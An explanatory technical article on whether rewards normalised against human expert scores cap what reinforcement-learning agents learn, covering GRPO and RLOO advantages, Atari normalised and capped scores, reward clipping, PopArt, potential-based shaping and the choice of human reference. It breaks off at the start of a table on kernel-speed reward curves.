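# Rewards measured against human experts, and whether they limit what agents learn

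## How a reward is measured against human performance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a set of coding problems, receives a number that grades the result (the reward), and adjusts itself to make well-graded behaviour more likely. Researchers often rescale the reward, or the results they publish after training, so that 0 is the score of a weak baseline, such as random play, and 1 is the score of a human expert. An agent at 0.5 scores halfway between the two. On many tasks agents now score above 1, and whether the expert's score then limits further learning depends on how the training procedure uses it.

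### From reward to learning

An agent chooses actions using its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every action available in a given situation. In current systems the rule is a neural network, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. An attempt is one run at a task from start to finish, such as a video game played until game over or a language model's complete answer to one question. A game gives rewards along the way, while a language model often gets just one, at the end. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) states the usual objective as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

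Either way the agent ends up with a total for the attempt and no account of which actions earned it. Policy-gradient methods deal with this rather bluntly. They compare the attempt's reward with a baseline, meaning roughly what one would have expected on that task. If the attempt did better, they make all of its actions slightly more probable, and if it did worse, slightly less. In symbols, for a task $x$, an attempt $y$ with reward $R$, and a baseline $B$:

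$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A = R - B$$

Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes this attempt more likely. The small number $\alpha$ is a step size. The sign of the advantage, $A$, determines whether the policy moves towards the attempt or away from it, and the magnitude of $A$ determines how far. Williams introduced the method in 1992, and *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) presents his estimator, REINFORCE with a baseline, in this form.

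Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the agent learn from comparisons. If every attempt at a task earns between 90 and 100, an update without a baseline pushes up the probability of every sampled attempt, the bad ones nearly as hard as the good ones, and the useful signal is a small difference between large pushes. Subtracting 95 leaves only the difference. This does not change the average update, provided that the baseline does not depend on the attempt in question. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a short proof. Because probabilities sum to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own attempts, and so does that gradient multiplied by a constant baseline. With a baseline, a reward of 1 pushes an attempt's probability up if the baseline is 0.6 and down if it is 1.4.

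Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline. A method that needs less compute has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another, which gives a group-relative advantage. Two versions of this method are in common use.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO, takes a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

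$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models and credits to Kool and colleagues (2019), compares each attempt with the mean of the *other* attempts and does not divide:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If four attempts at one task earn 2, 4, 5 and 9, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.55. GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. RLOO compares each attempt with the mean of the others, so the attempt that earned 9 has a baseline of 3.67 (the mean of 2, 4 and 5) and an advantage of 5.33, while the others get −4, −1.33 and 0. The RLOO advantage equals the difference from the group mean multiplied by $G/(G-1)$,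 where $G$ is the number of attempts, so the factor here is 4/3. Apart from this factor, the two methods differ only in GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Its effect is easiest to see with pass/fail rewards, which are common in training on mathematics. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) pairs GRPO with an automatic verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If four of eight attempts at a question are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, the rewards vary less, so the divisor is smaller and the correct attempt gets 2.65. The corresponding RLOO figures are 0.57 and 1. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on questions where nearly all the attempts get the same result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias that has a benefit,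 since dropping the division also weakens the signal from hard questions that the model has only just begun to get right. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, both formulas give every attempt an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This is called saturation when it happens on nearly every task and the shared reward is the highest available.

Neither the clipping rule nor the reference-policy penalty in GRPO's full objective uses a human score, though both could be confused with measuring a reward against human performance. The clipping rule, which GRPO inherits from PPO, limits how far one update can change the probability of an action and does not change the reward. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference policy, typically an earlier version of the same model.

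### The normalised score

The scale on which a human expert is 1 comes from this formula:

$$z = \frac{s - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $z$ is the normalised score, $s$ is the raw score, $s_{\text{low}}$ is the lower anchor (the score that becomes 0), and $s_{\text{human}}$ is the human reference (the score that becomes 1).

Take Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The score tables in *Agent57* (2020), DeepMind's paper on an agent of that name, put random play at 1.7 points and the average human at 30.5. The gap between them, 28.8 points, is the unit of measurement. An agent that scores 16.1 has a normalised score of (16.1 − 1.7) / 28.8 = 0.5. One that scores 30.5 gets exactly 1. Agent57 itself averaged 790.4 points, which comes to 27.4, and MuZero, another DeepMind agent, scored 864, which comes to 29.9. (An agent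 that never hits a brick gets −0.06, slightly worse than random.)

The normalised score keeps rising at the same rate past 1, the human level. An extra 28.8 points adds 1 to the score whether the agent is a beginner or far better than the human. Averages over many games can therefore get very large. Fan and Xiao's agent reached a mean of 9,620% of the human level across 57 Atari games.

The formula would have an upper limit if the designer used a game's lowest and highest possible scores as the two reference points, because every result would then fall between 0 and 1. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, describes this option and traces the general version of the formula to Bellemare and colleagues (2013). A score scaled this way no longer shows how the agent compares with a person, which is what most readers want to know.

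### A way of reporting Atari results

The human version spread after 2015, when Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image with the same settings throughout. They needed some way to show all of those results together. Raw scores would not do, because Pong runs from −21 to 21 while Chopper Command, as Fan notes, goes up to 999,900. The chart in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* has the solution: a professional games tester at 100%, random play at 0%, and DQN's percentage for each game. (How good that tester was is in dispute: Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the baseline a beginner's.)

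DQN trained on the game's own rewards, clipped to lie between −1 and 1, rather than on those percentages. The team had used a similar method in its earlier *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward −1. It did this to keep rewards similar in size so that one learning rate would work across games, but acknowledged that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

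In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are worth far more than pellets, but according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent trained with clipped rewards did not favour them. With Pop-Art, a method that makes clipping unnecessary by rescaling what the network has to predict, the agent learned to hunt the ghosts and scored higher. Across 57 games, the switch raised the normalised score by a mean of 34 percentage points but a median of only 0.4, so clipping did little harm in the typical game but a lot in a few. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still warns that clipping changes the objective and, outside Atari, can hide trade-offs that matter.

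This clipping limits the reward for each event, so every brick in Breakout counts as 1, but it does not limit how many bricks the agent can collect. An agent with clipped rewards still earns more for clearing a second wall than for stopping after the first. The calculation does not use the human's score of 30.5 points, so clipping does not cap the agent at human level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation* (2019) follows the usual practice of training agents on the sign of each reward (−1, 0 or 1) and taking results from the original game scores, which it then normalised against human scores for the charts.

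The practice continues in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which uses the gap between human and random scores to compare the losses of different agents across 26 games, so that the colours on a chart are comparable.

### The capped score and what it hides

The mean of a normalised score has an awkward property, which is that one spectacular game can pay for several disasters. MuZero's result in Beam Rider was 27,469% of the human level, enough on its own to add about 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games. In Venture, meanwhile, it did no better than random play. *Agent57* therefore reported a second figure, the capped human-normalised score:

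$$z_{\text{capped}} = \max\{\min\{z, 1\}, 0\}$$

The capped score counts any result above the human reference as 1 and any result below random play as 0. Its mean reaches 100% only if the agent matches or beats the human reference in every game, which Agent57 was the first to do. Of the agents in the comparison, MuZero had the highest uncapped mean (5,662%, against 4,766% for Agent57) but the lowest capped mean (89.9%).

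For the question that DeepMind was asking, whether a single agent could reach the human benchmark everywhere, the capped score is a sensible measure. But it throws away a great deal, as one can see by working out both scores from the raw results in the paper:

| Game | Agent57, normalised | Agent57, capped | MuZero, normalised | MuZero, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 18.1 | 1 | 274.7 | 1 |
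| Breakout | 27.4 | 1 | 29.9 | 1 |
| Pong | 1.17 | 1 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Skiing | 1.01 | 1 | −1.01 | 0 |
| Venture | 2.21 | 1 | 0.00 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, one agent scored fifteen times as high as the other, but their capped scores are identical. Agent57 also gets the same capped score in Skiing, where it narrowly beat the human, as in Breakout, where it won by a wide margin. Capped scores have a floor too, so MuZero gets the same score in Skiing, where it did much worse than random play, as in Venture, where it failed. Fan likewise complains that a capped score of 100% shows that an agent passed the human but not by how much.

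None of this had any effect on Agent57's learning. The settings in the paper list a transformation of the game's own rewards,

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + 0.001x,$$

which compresses large values. It turns 100 into about 9.2 and 10,000 into about 109, and it never stops rising. The human scores came in afterwards, when the researchers wrote up the results.

### From a reporting scale to a training reward

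If a designer uses the human score in training, the result is a human-normalised reward, and the same formulas now help determine what the agent learns. If a team trains a Breakout agent on the uncapped score and publishes the capped one, the agent may well reach 790 points, but the published figure will be 1, which hides how well it plays. If the team instead trains on the capped score, 30.5 points and 790 points earn the same reward, so the agent gains nothing from the higher score.

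A general form for such a reward is

$$r = f(\min\{z, c\}),$$

and it contains four choices:

- the lower anchor, which might be random play in a game or, in a task of speeding up a program, the running time of the code as the agent found it;
- the human reference, that is, whose score counts as 1, and under what conditions they earned it;
- the reward curve $f$, which turns normalised scores into reward (a straight line is the simplest, but a designer can make progress near the expert's level worth more or less than progress elsewhere);
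- the cap $c$, the level above which a better score earns nothing more, which may be 1, or 2, or absent.

If the reward is a linear function of the agent's score and has no cap, the human reference is only a unit of measurement, as in the Atari charts. People who work on language models tend to call any adjustment of this sort "reward shaping", and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) applies the phrase even to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the strict sense, shaping means adding a bonus of a particular mathematical form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

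### Three different ceilings

When an agent's results level off near a human's, people say it has hit a ceiling. They use the word for at least three situations that need different remedies.

One limit is a cap on the reward, which the designer writes into the formula and can remove. With a cap of 1 in Breakout, the reward stops rising at 30.5 points, even though hundreds more points are possible.

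Another is the best score that the task allows. Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so no agent can exceed 21, which is a human-normalised score of 1.18. In Skiing the optimal score is −3,272 and the human's is −4,336.9, so the highest possible normalised score is 1.08. Breakout probably has a limit too, though a much higher one. MuZero scored 864.00 and a variant of an older agent, R2D2, scored 863.92, and two such different algorithms are unlikely to have matched so closely unless the game limited them both. Experimenters can also create a limit by accident. Toromanoff and colleagues observe that in easy games like Atlantis a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the playing time allowed, and that several agents had nearly identical published scores because they had all reached the same 30-minute limit. They could have scored higher with a longer time limit,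 but not with a different reward.

The last kind of ceiling is the judge's ability to tell good work from better work. In Breakout, the program counts the points, so nobody has to judge the play. Many tasks have no such counter, and the reward comes from a person's rating or from a model that learned to imitate people's ratings. Suppose a rater can tell a wrong proof from a correct one but not a correct proof from a brilliant one. The correct proof and the brilliant one earn the same mark, so the agent gets no signal towards brilliance, even though the reward formula has no cap and there is plenty of room to improve at mathematics. Raising the maximum mark from 10 to 100 would not change that, because the rater still could not see the difference.

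## What the choice of human reference changes

It is tempting to argue that if a reward puts the human expert at 1, an agent trained on it cannot learn to go past 1. The argument has more steps than it seems to:

1. An attempt at the expert's level earns a reward of 1.
2. No attempt can earn more than 1.
3. Training pushes an agent towards better attempts only if they earn more reward.
4. So nothing pushes the agent past the expert's level.

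Step 1 is true by definition, and step 3 is nearly true. (An agent can improve at a task by accident, for instance because of something it learned on another task, but the reward for this task will not have caused the improvement.) Step 2, which usually goes unstated, is true only if the score is capped or the task runs out of points. The normalised score has no maximum of its own, and Agent57 reached 27.4 in Breakout. People probably assume step 2 because 1 is the maximum on many other scales, such as probabilities, pass/fail marks and exam scores, where 1 is 100%.

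Another version of the argument skips step 2 and relies on the idea that a human-normalised reward trains the agent to match the expert. But this reward contains no moves to copy, and with a straight-line reward curve it keeps rising past 1, the expert's score. Once a policy averages more than 1, training lowers the probability of attempts that only match the expert. The idea would be right for imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy a person's recorded moves, or for a reward that fell as the agent's score moved away from 1 in either direction.

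### Rescaling the reward

For a single task with no cap, the human's score does almost nothing to learning, and the proof takes a few lines. Normalising is a change of units. It replaces the raw reward $r$ with $r' = ar + b$, where

$$a = \frac{1}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{low}}}, \qquad b = \frac{-s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{low}}}.$$

Take a group of attempts at one task whose raw rewards have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After the change of units, the mean is $am + b$. The standard deviation is $a\sigma$, because adding a constant to every reward does not alter their spread. The new GRPO advantage is therefore

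$$\frac{(ar_i + b) - (am + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

which is the old one. For RLOO, write $m_{-i}$ for the mean of the other attempts:

$$(ar_i + b) - (am_{-i} + b) = a\,(r_i - m_{-i}).$$

The constant $b$ cancels in both GRPO and RLOO because it shifts an attempt's reward and its baseline equally. The factor $a$ cancels in GRPO but remains in RLOO.

Suppose four attempts at a game score 30, 50, 60 and 100 points, and random play scores 10. A weak human scores 60 and a strong one 510, so the gap between human and random play is 50 or 500 points, depending on which human is the reference.

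| Raw score | Reward, weak human | Reward, strong human | GRPO advantage, either human | RLOO advantage, weak human | RLOO advantage, strong human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −1.18 | −0.80 | −0.080 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.027 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.57 | 1.07 | 0.107 |

One attempt matches the weak human and another does much better, but no attempt gets even a fifth of the way to matching the strong human. GRPO makes identical updates in both cases. RLOO's updates point in the same direction but are ten times smaller with the strong human. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate ten times higher would restore their size. Adam, a widely used optimiser, makes most of this correction automatically because it divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

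The proof depends on some conditions. Implementations of GRPO usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a reference strong enough to shrink the differences between rewards to about that size would weaken the updates. Also, $a$ has to be positive. If the lower anchor is the running time of some existing code and the human's version is slower, the gap has the wrong sign and worse work receives a higher reward. The reference may differ between groups, as long as every attempt within a group is measured against the same one.

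### Where the human's score does matter

$a$ and $b$ cancel because they apply to the whole reward, once per attempt, and because nothing else in training has a fixed scale. Real training runs often break one of these conditions.

With a separate penalty for failure, the choice of human changes the GRPO advantages. For example, an agent might write programs, with a working program earning its normalised score and a crash earning −1 whoever the human is. If the attempt that scored 30 points crashes instead, the rewards against the weak human are −1, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.8, and the advantages are −1.61, 0.15, 0.34 and 1.12. Against the strong human, the rewards are −1, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.18, and the advantages are −1.73, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.70. The best program's advantage is more than seven times that of the worst working program with the weak human, but only 1.4 times with the strong human. With the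 strong human, the agent therefore mostly learns not to crash and learns little about writing a better program.

The reference also changes which behaviour is best, and adjusting the learning rate cannot undo that. Suppose the agent can submit a safe program worth 60 points or a risky rewrite worth 100 when it works. The rewrite earns a higher average reward than the safe program if it crashes less than about 29% of the time when measured against the weak human, but the limit falls to about 7% against the strong human. A stronger reference therefore makes the agent more cautious, which is probably not what a designer wants from using a champion as the standard.

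The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point can have a similar effect. It is known as a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, then multiplying the reward by $a$ amounts to dividing $\beta$ by $a$:

$$a\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = a\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

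The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the attempts worth 60 and 100 points are equally likely at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1. Against the weak human, their rewards differ by 0.8, and the odds in favour of the better attempt become $e^8$, or about 3,000 to 1. Against the strong human, their rewards differ by 0.08 and the odds become $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2 to 1, so the policy stays much closer to where it began.

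Whether this happens depends on where the penalty enters the calculation. GRPO, as *Part I* describes it, puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward. The penalty is then weighed against advantages already scaled to a standard size, so the human reference cancels out. The reference still matters if a team subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing GRPO advantages, or uses RLOO instead.

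The constant $b$ can also cause problems if a designer applies the formula to the reward at each step of a game instead of to the final total. It then adds $bT$ to the total for an attempt that lasts $T$ steps, and $T$ usually differs between attempts. For example, if a 10-step game yields 5 points and a 100-step game yields 8, subtracting 0.1 at every step leaves 4 for the short game and −2 for the long one, so the agent learns to finish early. Adding 0.1 at every step instead lets the agent earn reward by stalling.

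When an agent is free to prolong a game, its behavior can depend heavily on where zero lies on the reward scale. In Tennis, another Atari game, random exploration loses far more points than it wins, and Toromanoff and colleagues observe that agents effectively learn to do nothing, for example by never serving. This keeps the score at 0, which is better than losing. With a small penalty at each step, the same stalling would reduce the agent's total reward.

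### A training run with a different yardstick

A clean test of how the human reference affects learning would be to train the same agent twice on the same tasks, changing only whether its reward is measured against a weak human's score or a strong one's. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar design, but its reference was a computed estimate instead of a human score.

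The researchers used GRPO, with groups of 64 attempts and no KL penalty, to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs for a selection puzzle. Each program has to choose the set of items with the highest total value. Some pairs gain or lose value when chosen together, some items require others, and some exclude each other. The reward gave a weight of 0.1 to the format of the answer, 0.2 to checks such as whether the program ran, and 0.7 to the normalised value of the program's solution. A solution that broke any rule got zero for value.

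To normalise the value, the researchers divided it by an estimate of the best possible value and clamped the result between 0 and 1. For the contribution from pairs, their usual estimate took the average of the positive pair values and multiplied it by the largest number of such pairs that could count. The alternative added up the largest pair values instead. If the positive pair values are 10, 6, 2 and 2, and there is room for three pairs, the usual estimate is 15 and the alternative 18. Leaving single items aside, a solution worth 12 earns 0.80 with one and 0.67 with the other. The alternative is never the lower of the two, so it works like a stronger reference. (When there is room for every positive pair, the two are equal.)

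The trained models produced valid solutions to 97.8% of test problems with the usual estimate and 70.4% with the alternative. The average distance from the best solution any method had found rose from 4.1% to 31.1%. Part of this increase comes from the drop in valid solutions, because the researchers counted every invalid solution as 100% away.

Each average comes from three runs with different random seeds, and the runs with the alternative estimate varied widely. Their pass rates were 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so the average of 70.4% is not close to any of them, and the best run was slightly above the average for the original recipe. The experiment is good evidence that changing the human reference can spoil a training run, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is on average.

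GRPO cancels a change of units, so the estimate may have mattered because it changed only part of the reward. A higher estimate lowers the reward for valid solutions but not for a well-formatted program that runs, so the model gains less from obeying the rules of the puzzle. The failures are consistent with this explanation. Of the 3,000 test outputs under the alternative, 829 broke a constraint and 59 ran out of time. But the change in the balance looks modest and may not explain why two of the three runs collapsed. The clamp may also have contributed, because every value above the estimate gets the same reward of 1, and raising the estimate moves that cut-off. The experiment did not separate the two effects.

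Another of the team's experiments gives some support to the idea that the balance between the parts matters. They added a bonus for beating the score of a greedy algorithm, which keeps taking the item that looks best at the moment. The bonus, 1 plus ten times the normalised margin of victory, was large compared with the other terms. The pass rate fell to 65.3%, and Massoudi and colleagues think the variation in this bonus obscured the signal to obey the constraints.

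The study used a human standard only in the evaluation, not in the reward. To test whether training had merely recovered what a competent person would write, the researchers specified a solver by hand, based on the same general method that the trained models had come to use. It solved 95.6% of the problems validly and was 5.3% from the best known solutions on average. One program from each trained model, reused unchanged on the whole test set, did slightly better, at 97.9% and 4.3%.

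### Why dividing by a human score is not shaping

Shaping, in the strict sense, comes with a theorem. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing which policies are best. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

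where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential is a bit like height. Climbing earns a bonus and descending costs one, so an agent cannot profit from walking in circles. Over an attempt that starts in $s_0$ and ends after $T$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The theorem also states the converse, that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which adding it makes a worse policy look best.

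Dividing by a human score multiplies the reward by a constant, whereas shaping adds a term to it. The division can be written as adding $(1/h - 1)\,r$ to $r$, but this term depends on the reward just earned and is not, in general, a difference between potentials. Division still preserves the best policy, because a policy that earns more than another on average also earns more after both totals are divided by the same positive number.

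The distinction matters when a reward has several parts. Adding a shaping bonus to any mixture of scores and penalties leaves the best policy unchanged, but dividing one part by a human score can change it, as the crashing programs show.

Subtracting the lower anchor counts as potential-based shaping if it happens once, at the end. If every earlier state has a potential of $s_{\text{low}}$ and the final state has a potential of 0, then without discounting the bonus is 0 at every step except the last, where it is $-s_{\text{low}}$. Adding a constant at every step doesn't count as shaping in games that can end early or late, because no potential produces it.

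### The reference as a weight across tasks

The human's score mostly cancels out when an agent trains on one task, but it helps determine which tasks count most when one agent trains on many.

In Private Eye, an Atari detective game, the usual figures are 24.9 points for random play and 69,571.3 for the human, a gap of 69,546.4. In Breakout the gap is 28.8. After normalisation, a raw point is worth a reward of about 0.035 in Breakout and 0.000014 in Private Eye, so the Breakout point counts about 2,400 times as much. This may be sensible, because points in different games aren't naturally comparable and Private Eye would outweigh nearly every other game on raw scores. Some number has to set the relative value of points across games, and this method uses the human's score.

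If an agent meets task $k$ with probability $p_k$, and $h_k$ is the gap between the human and the lower anchor in that task, the average human-normalised reward is, apart from a constant,

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{h_k}\,\mathbb{E}[s_k].$$

A task's weight depends only on the ratio of its frequency to its gap, so halving the gap has the same effect on the average update as presenting the task twice as often, provided the method does not rescale the advantages afterwards. These weights matter because networks have limited size and training time, and progress in one game can come at the expense of another. If a network could play every game perfectly, the weights would not matter in the end, since the best policy for the sum would also be the best for each game.

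Games get a large weight if the human happened to play them badly. The reference also matters after the agent passes the human. An agent at human level in both Breakout and Skiing can still gain 28.9 on the human scale by matching MuZero in Breakout, but at most 0.08 in Skiing. Without a cap, the human reference can therefore draw training towards the games in which the human was easiest to beat. Private Eye has the opposite problem. Lu and colleagues found policies there that collected only the small reward in the opening scene. Even 100 points in that game would be worth just 0.0014 on the human scale, a weak signal in an update shared with Breakout.

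GRPO removes these weights because it scales the advantages in each group to a standard deviation of 1 (unless all the rewards are equal), whoever the human was. RLOO keeps the weights, and so does a hybrid that *Part I* recommends, which subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of tasks. Suppose a batch has two tasks with the same average reward. In the first, half the attempts earn 1 more than the average and half earn 1 less. In the second, the differences are only 0.01. GRPO gives advantages of ±1 in both tasks, while the hybrid gives ±1.41 in the first and ±0.014 in the second.

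In the experiments in *Part I*, however, the hybrid did better than dividing by each group's own standard deviation. On easy questions, nearly all the attempts soon earned the same reward, so dividing by the very small standard deviation inflated the updates and made training unstable. On hard questions, the divisor made little difference. These were all mathematics questions, where a correct answer is always worth the same, so the hybrid's advantage may not carry over to tasks with very different human references.

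### PopArt and the size of rewards

Research on games had a way to balance tasks without a human reference years before GRPO. A point in Pong is worth 1, while an agent in Ms. Pac-Man can gain hundreds or thousands of points in a single step. An agent that learns both games at once tends to concentrate on the one with the larger numbers, as van Hasselt and Hessel (2018), in *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*, explain. Their remedy was PopArt, the method that had earlier made reward clipping unnecessary in single games. (The name is an acronym of the title.)

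PopArt keeps a running estimate of the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns that the network has to predict, and trains the network on the normalised values. This creates a problem. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, the same network output stands for a different number of points, so an update to the statistics would spoil predictions that were already good. PopArt corrects the last layer at the same moment. If that layer computes $w \cdot x + c$ from the features $x$, the prediction in points is $\sigma(w \cdot x + c) + \mu$. When the statistics change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, PopArt sets

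$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad c' = \frac{\sigma c + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'},$$

which leaves every prediction in points exactly as it was.

DeepMind tested PopArt by training one network on 57 Atari games. Without PopArt, the network reached a median of around 60% of the human level with clipped rewards and stayed near zero with unclipped rewards. With PopArt and unclipped rewards, its median was above the human level. DeepMind used the human scores only to report the results. The scale for training came from the agent's own returns, so it could adapt as the agent learned. As van Hasselt and Hessel point out, an agent may start to collect rewards more often as it improves, and a human score measured years earlier would not change to reflect that.

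PopArt also helps to show that the size of rewards can matter within a single task, if a network has to learn the baseline. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained an algorithm called A2C, which learns its baseline as PPO does, on Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all the rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained 12 agents in each condition, with and without PopArt. In the results, 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play:

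| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

The best policy is the same in every row, yet A2C learned essentially nothing at either extreme. PopArt fixed the failure with large rewards but not the one with small rewards. In these runs, A2C also received a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus had a fixed weight of 0.01, so it may have outweighed rewards a thousandth of their normal size, which could explain the remaining failure.

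Smaller changes can also matter. In simplified versions of Breakout and Freeway, Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. Cutting them to a tenth, the same factor that separates the weak and strong humans above, made no difference to A2C in Breakout. In Freeway, where a player earns nothing until it has crossed a busy road, the same cut reduced the agent's results to about 0.6% of their normal level.

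Some learning rules adapt to the size of rewards. Disco103, which researchers found by automated search, keeps an internal memory between updates. On Catch, it scored above 0.8 at every reward multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, it scored above 0.8 only from 1 to 1,000. Dividing rewards by a human score therefore does not change which policy is best, nor does it change GRPO's advantages, but its effect on other algorithms depends on the algorithm and the game.

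### Which human?

In Atari research, a score of 100% nearly always means the score of the games tester from the DQN study. To compare agents with the best human players instead, Toromanoff and colleagues looked up the world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games they used. On the scale where the tester scores 100%, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%.

An agent's apparent skill depends greatly on which human it is compared with. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, has a median score of about 200% on the usual scale. When the world records are set as 100% instead, its median is 4.2%, and it beats the record in two games.

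The comparison with the records is a little unfair, because people set them in sessions of several hours, while the published agents had 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore trained Rainbow again under stricter conditions and compared its results with and without a time limit. Without the limit, its median rose from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record level, and it beat the record in three games instead of one. Playing time explains a few individual results but very little of the gap in a typical game.

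Using the records in a training reward would have smaller effects. In the median game, the record is about 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score, so rewards would be about 44 times smaller. RLOO's advantages would shrink by the same factor, while GRPO's would not change.

The balance between games would change much more, at least for methods that keep the weights. The factor is 44 in the median game but 993 on average, so it must average more than 1,900 in the upper half of the games. Those games would contribute almost nothing to a shared update, while games in which the tester had come close to the record would keep nearly their full weight. For an agent with many tasks, the choice of human can determine which tasks most affect its training, even when that choice doesn't limit how good the agent can get.

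If the reward is capped at 1, the choice of human reference limits how much improvement the agent is rewarded for. In the median Atari game, the reward stops increasing about 2% of the way from random play to the world record if the tester is the reference, but keeps increasing up to the record if the record holder is.

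## How scores are converted into reward below and above the expert

The examples so far have mostly used a linear reward, where a given gain in score earns the same reward at every level. Many designers use a nonlinear one instead, so the reward for a small improvement can depend on whether the agent is worse than the expert, level with the expert or far ahead.

Most of the evidence comes from training language models to write fast kernels, which are programs that each run one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs neural networks. A computer can time a kernel and check its output, so the score is a measured outcome, and existing kernels can often be improved a lot.

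### Time saved or speed-up

A running time can be converted into a score in two ways, and people may call the reward "linear" in both cases. One way is to use an existing program as the lower anchor and divide the time an agent saves by the time a human expert saves. If the existing program takes 20 seconds and the expert's version takes 10, the normalised score for a running time of $t$ seconds is $(20 - t)/10$. A time of 5 seconds scores 1.5, 2.5 seconds scores 1.75, and a program that finished instantly would score 2. This reward has a maximum even without an explicit cap, because an agent cannot save more time than the existing program takes. The maximum is $t_{\text{start}}/(t_{\text{start}} - t_{\text{human}})$, so it would be 11 if the existing program took 11 seconds and the expert's version still took 10.

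The other way is to use the speed-up, $s = t_{\text{human}}/t$. If the expert's time is 10 seconds, a time of 5 seconds is a speed-up of 2 (usually written 2×) and 2.5 seconds is 4×. The formula sets no maximum, but the hardware limits how large the speed-up can get. Work on kernels nearly always uses speed-ups.

### The main curves

The table compares eight curves. The five columns on the right give the extra reward, in hundredths, for running 1% faster than the speed-up in the column's heading, where 1× is the expert's speed.

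| Curve | Reward at speed-up $s$ | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 4× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
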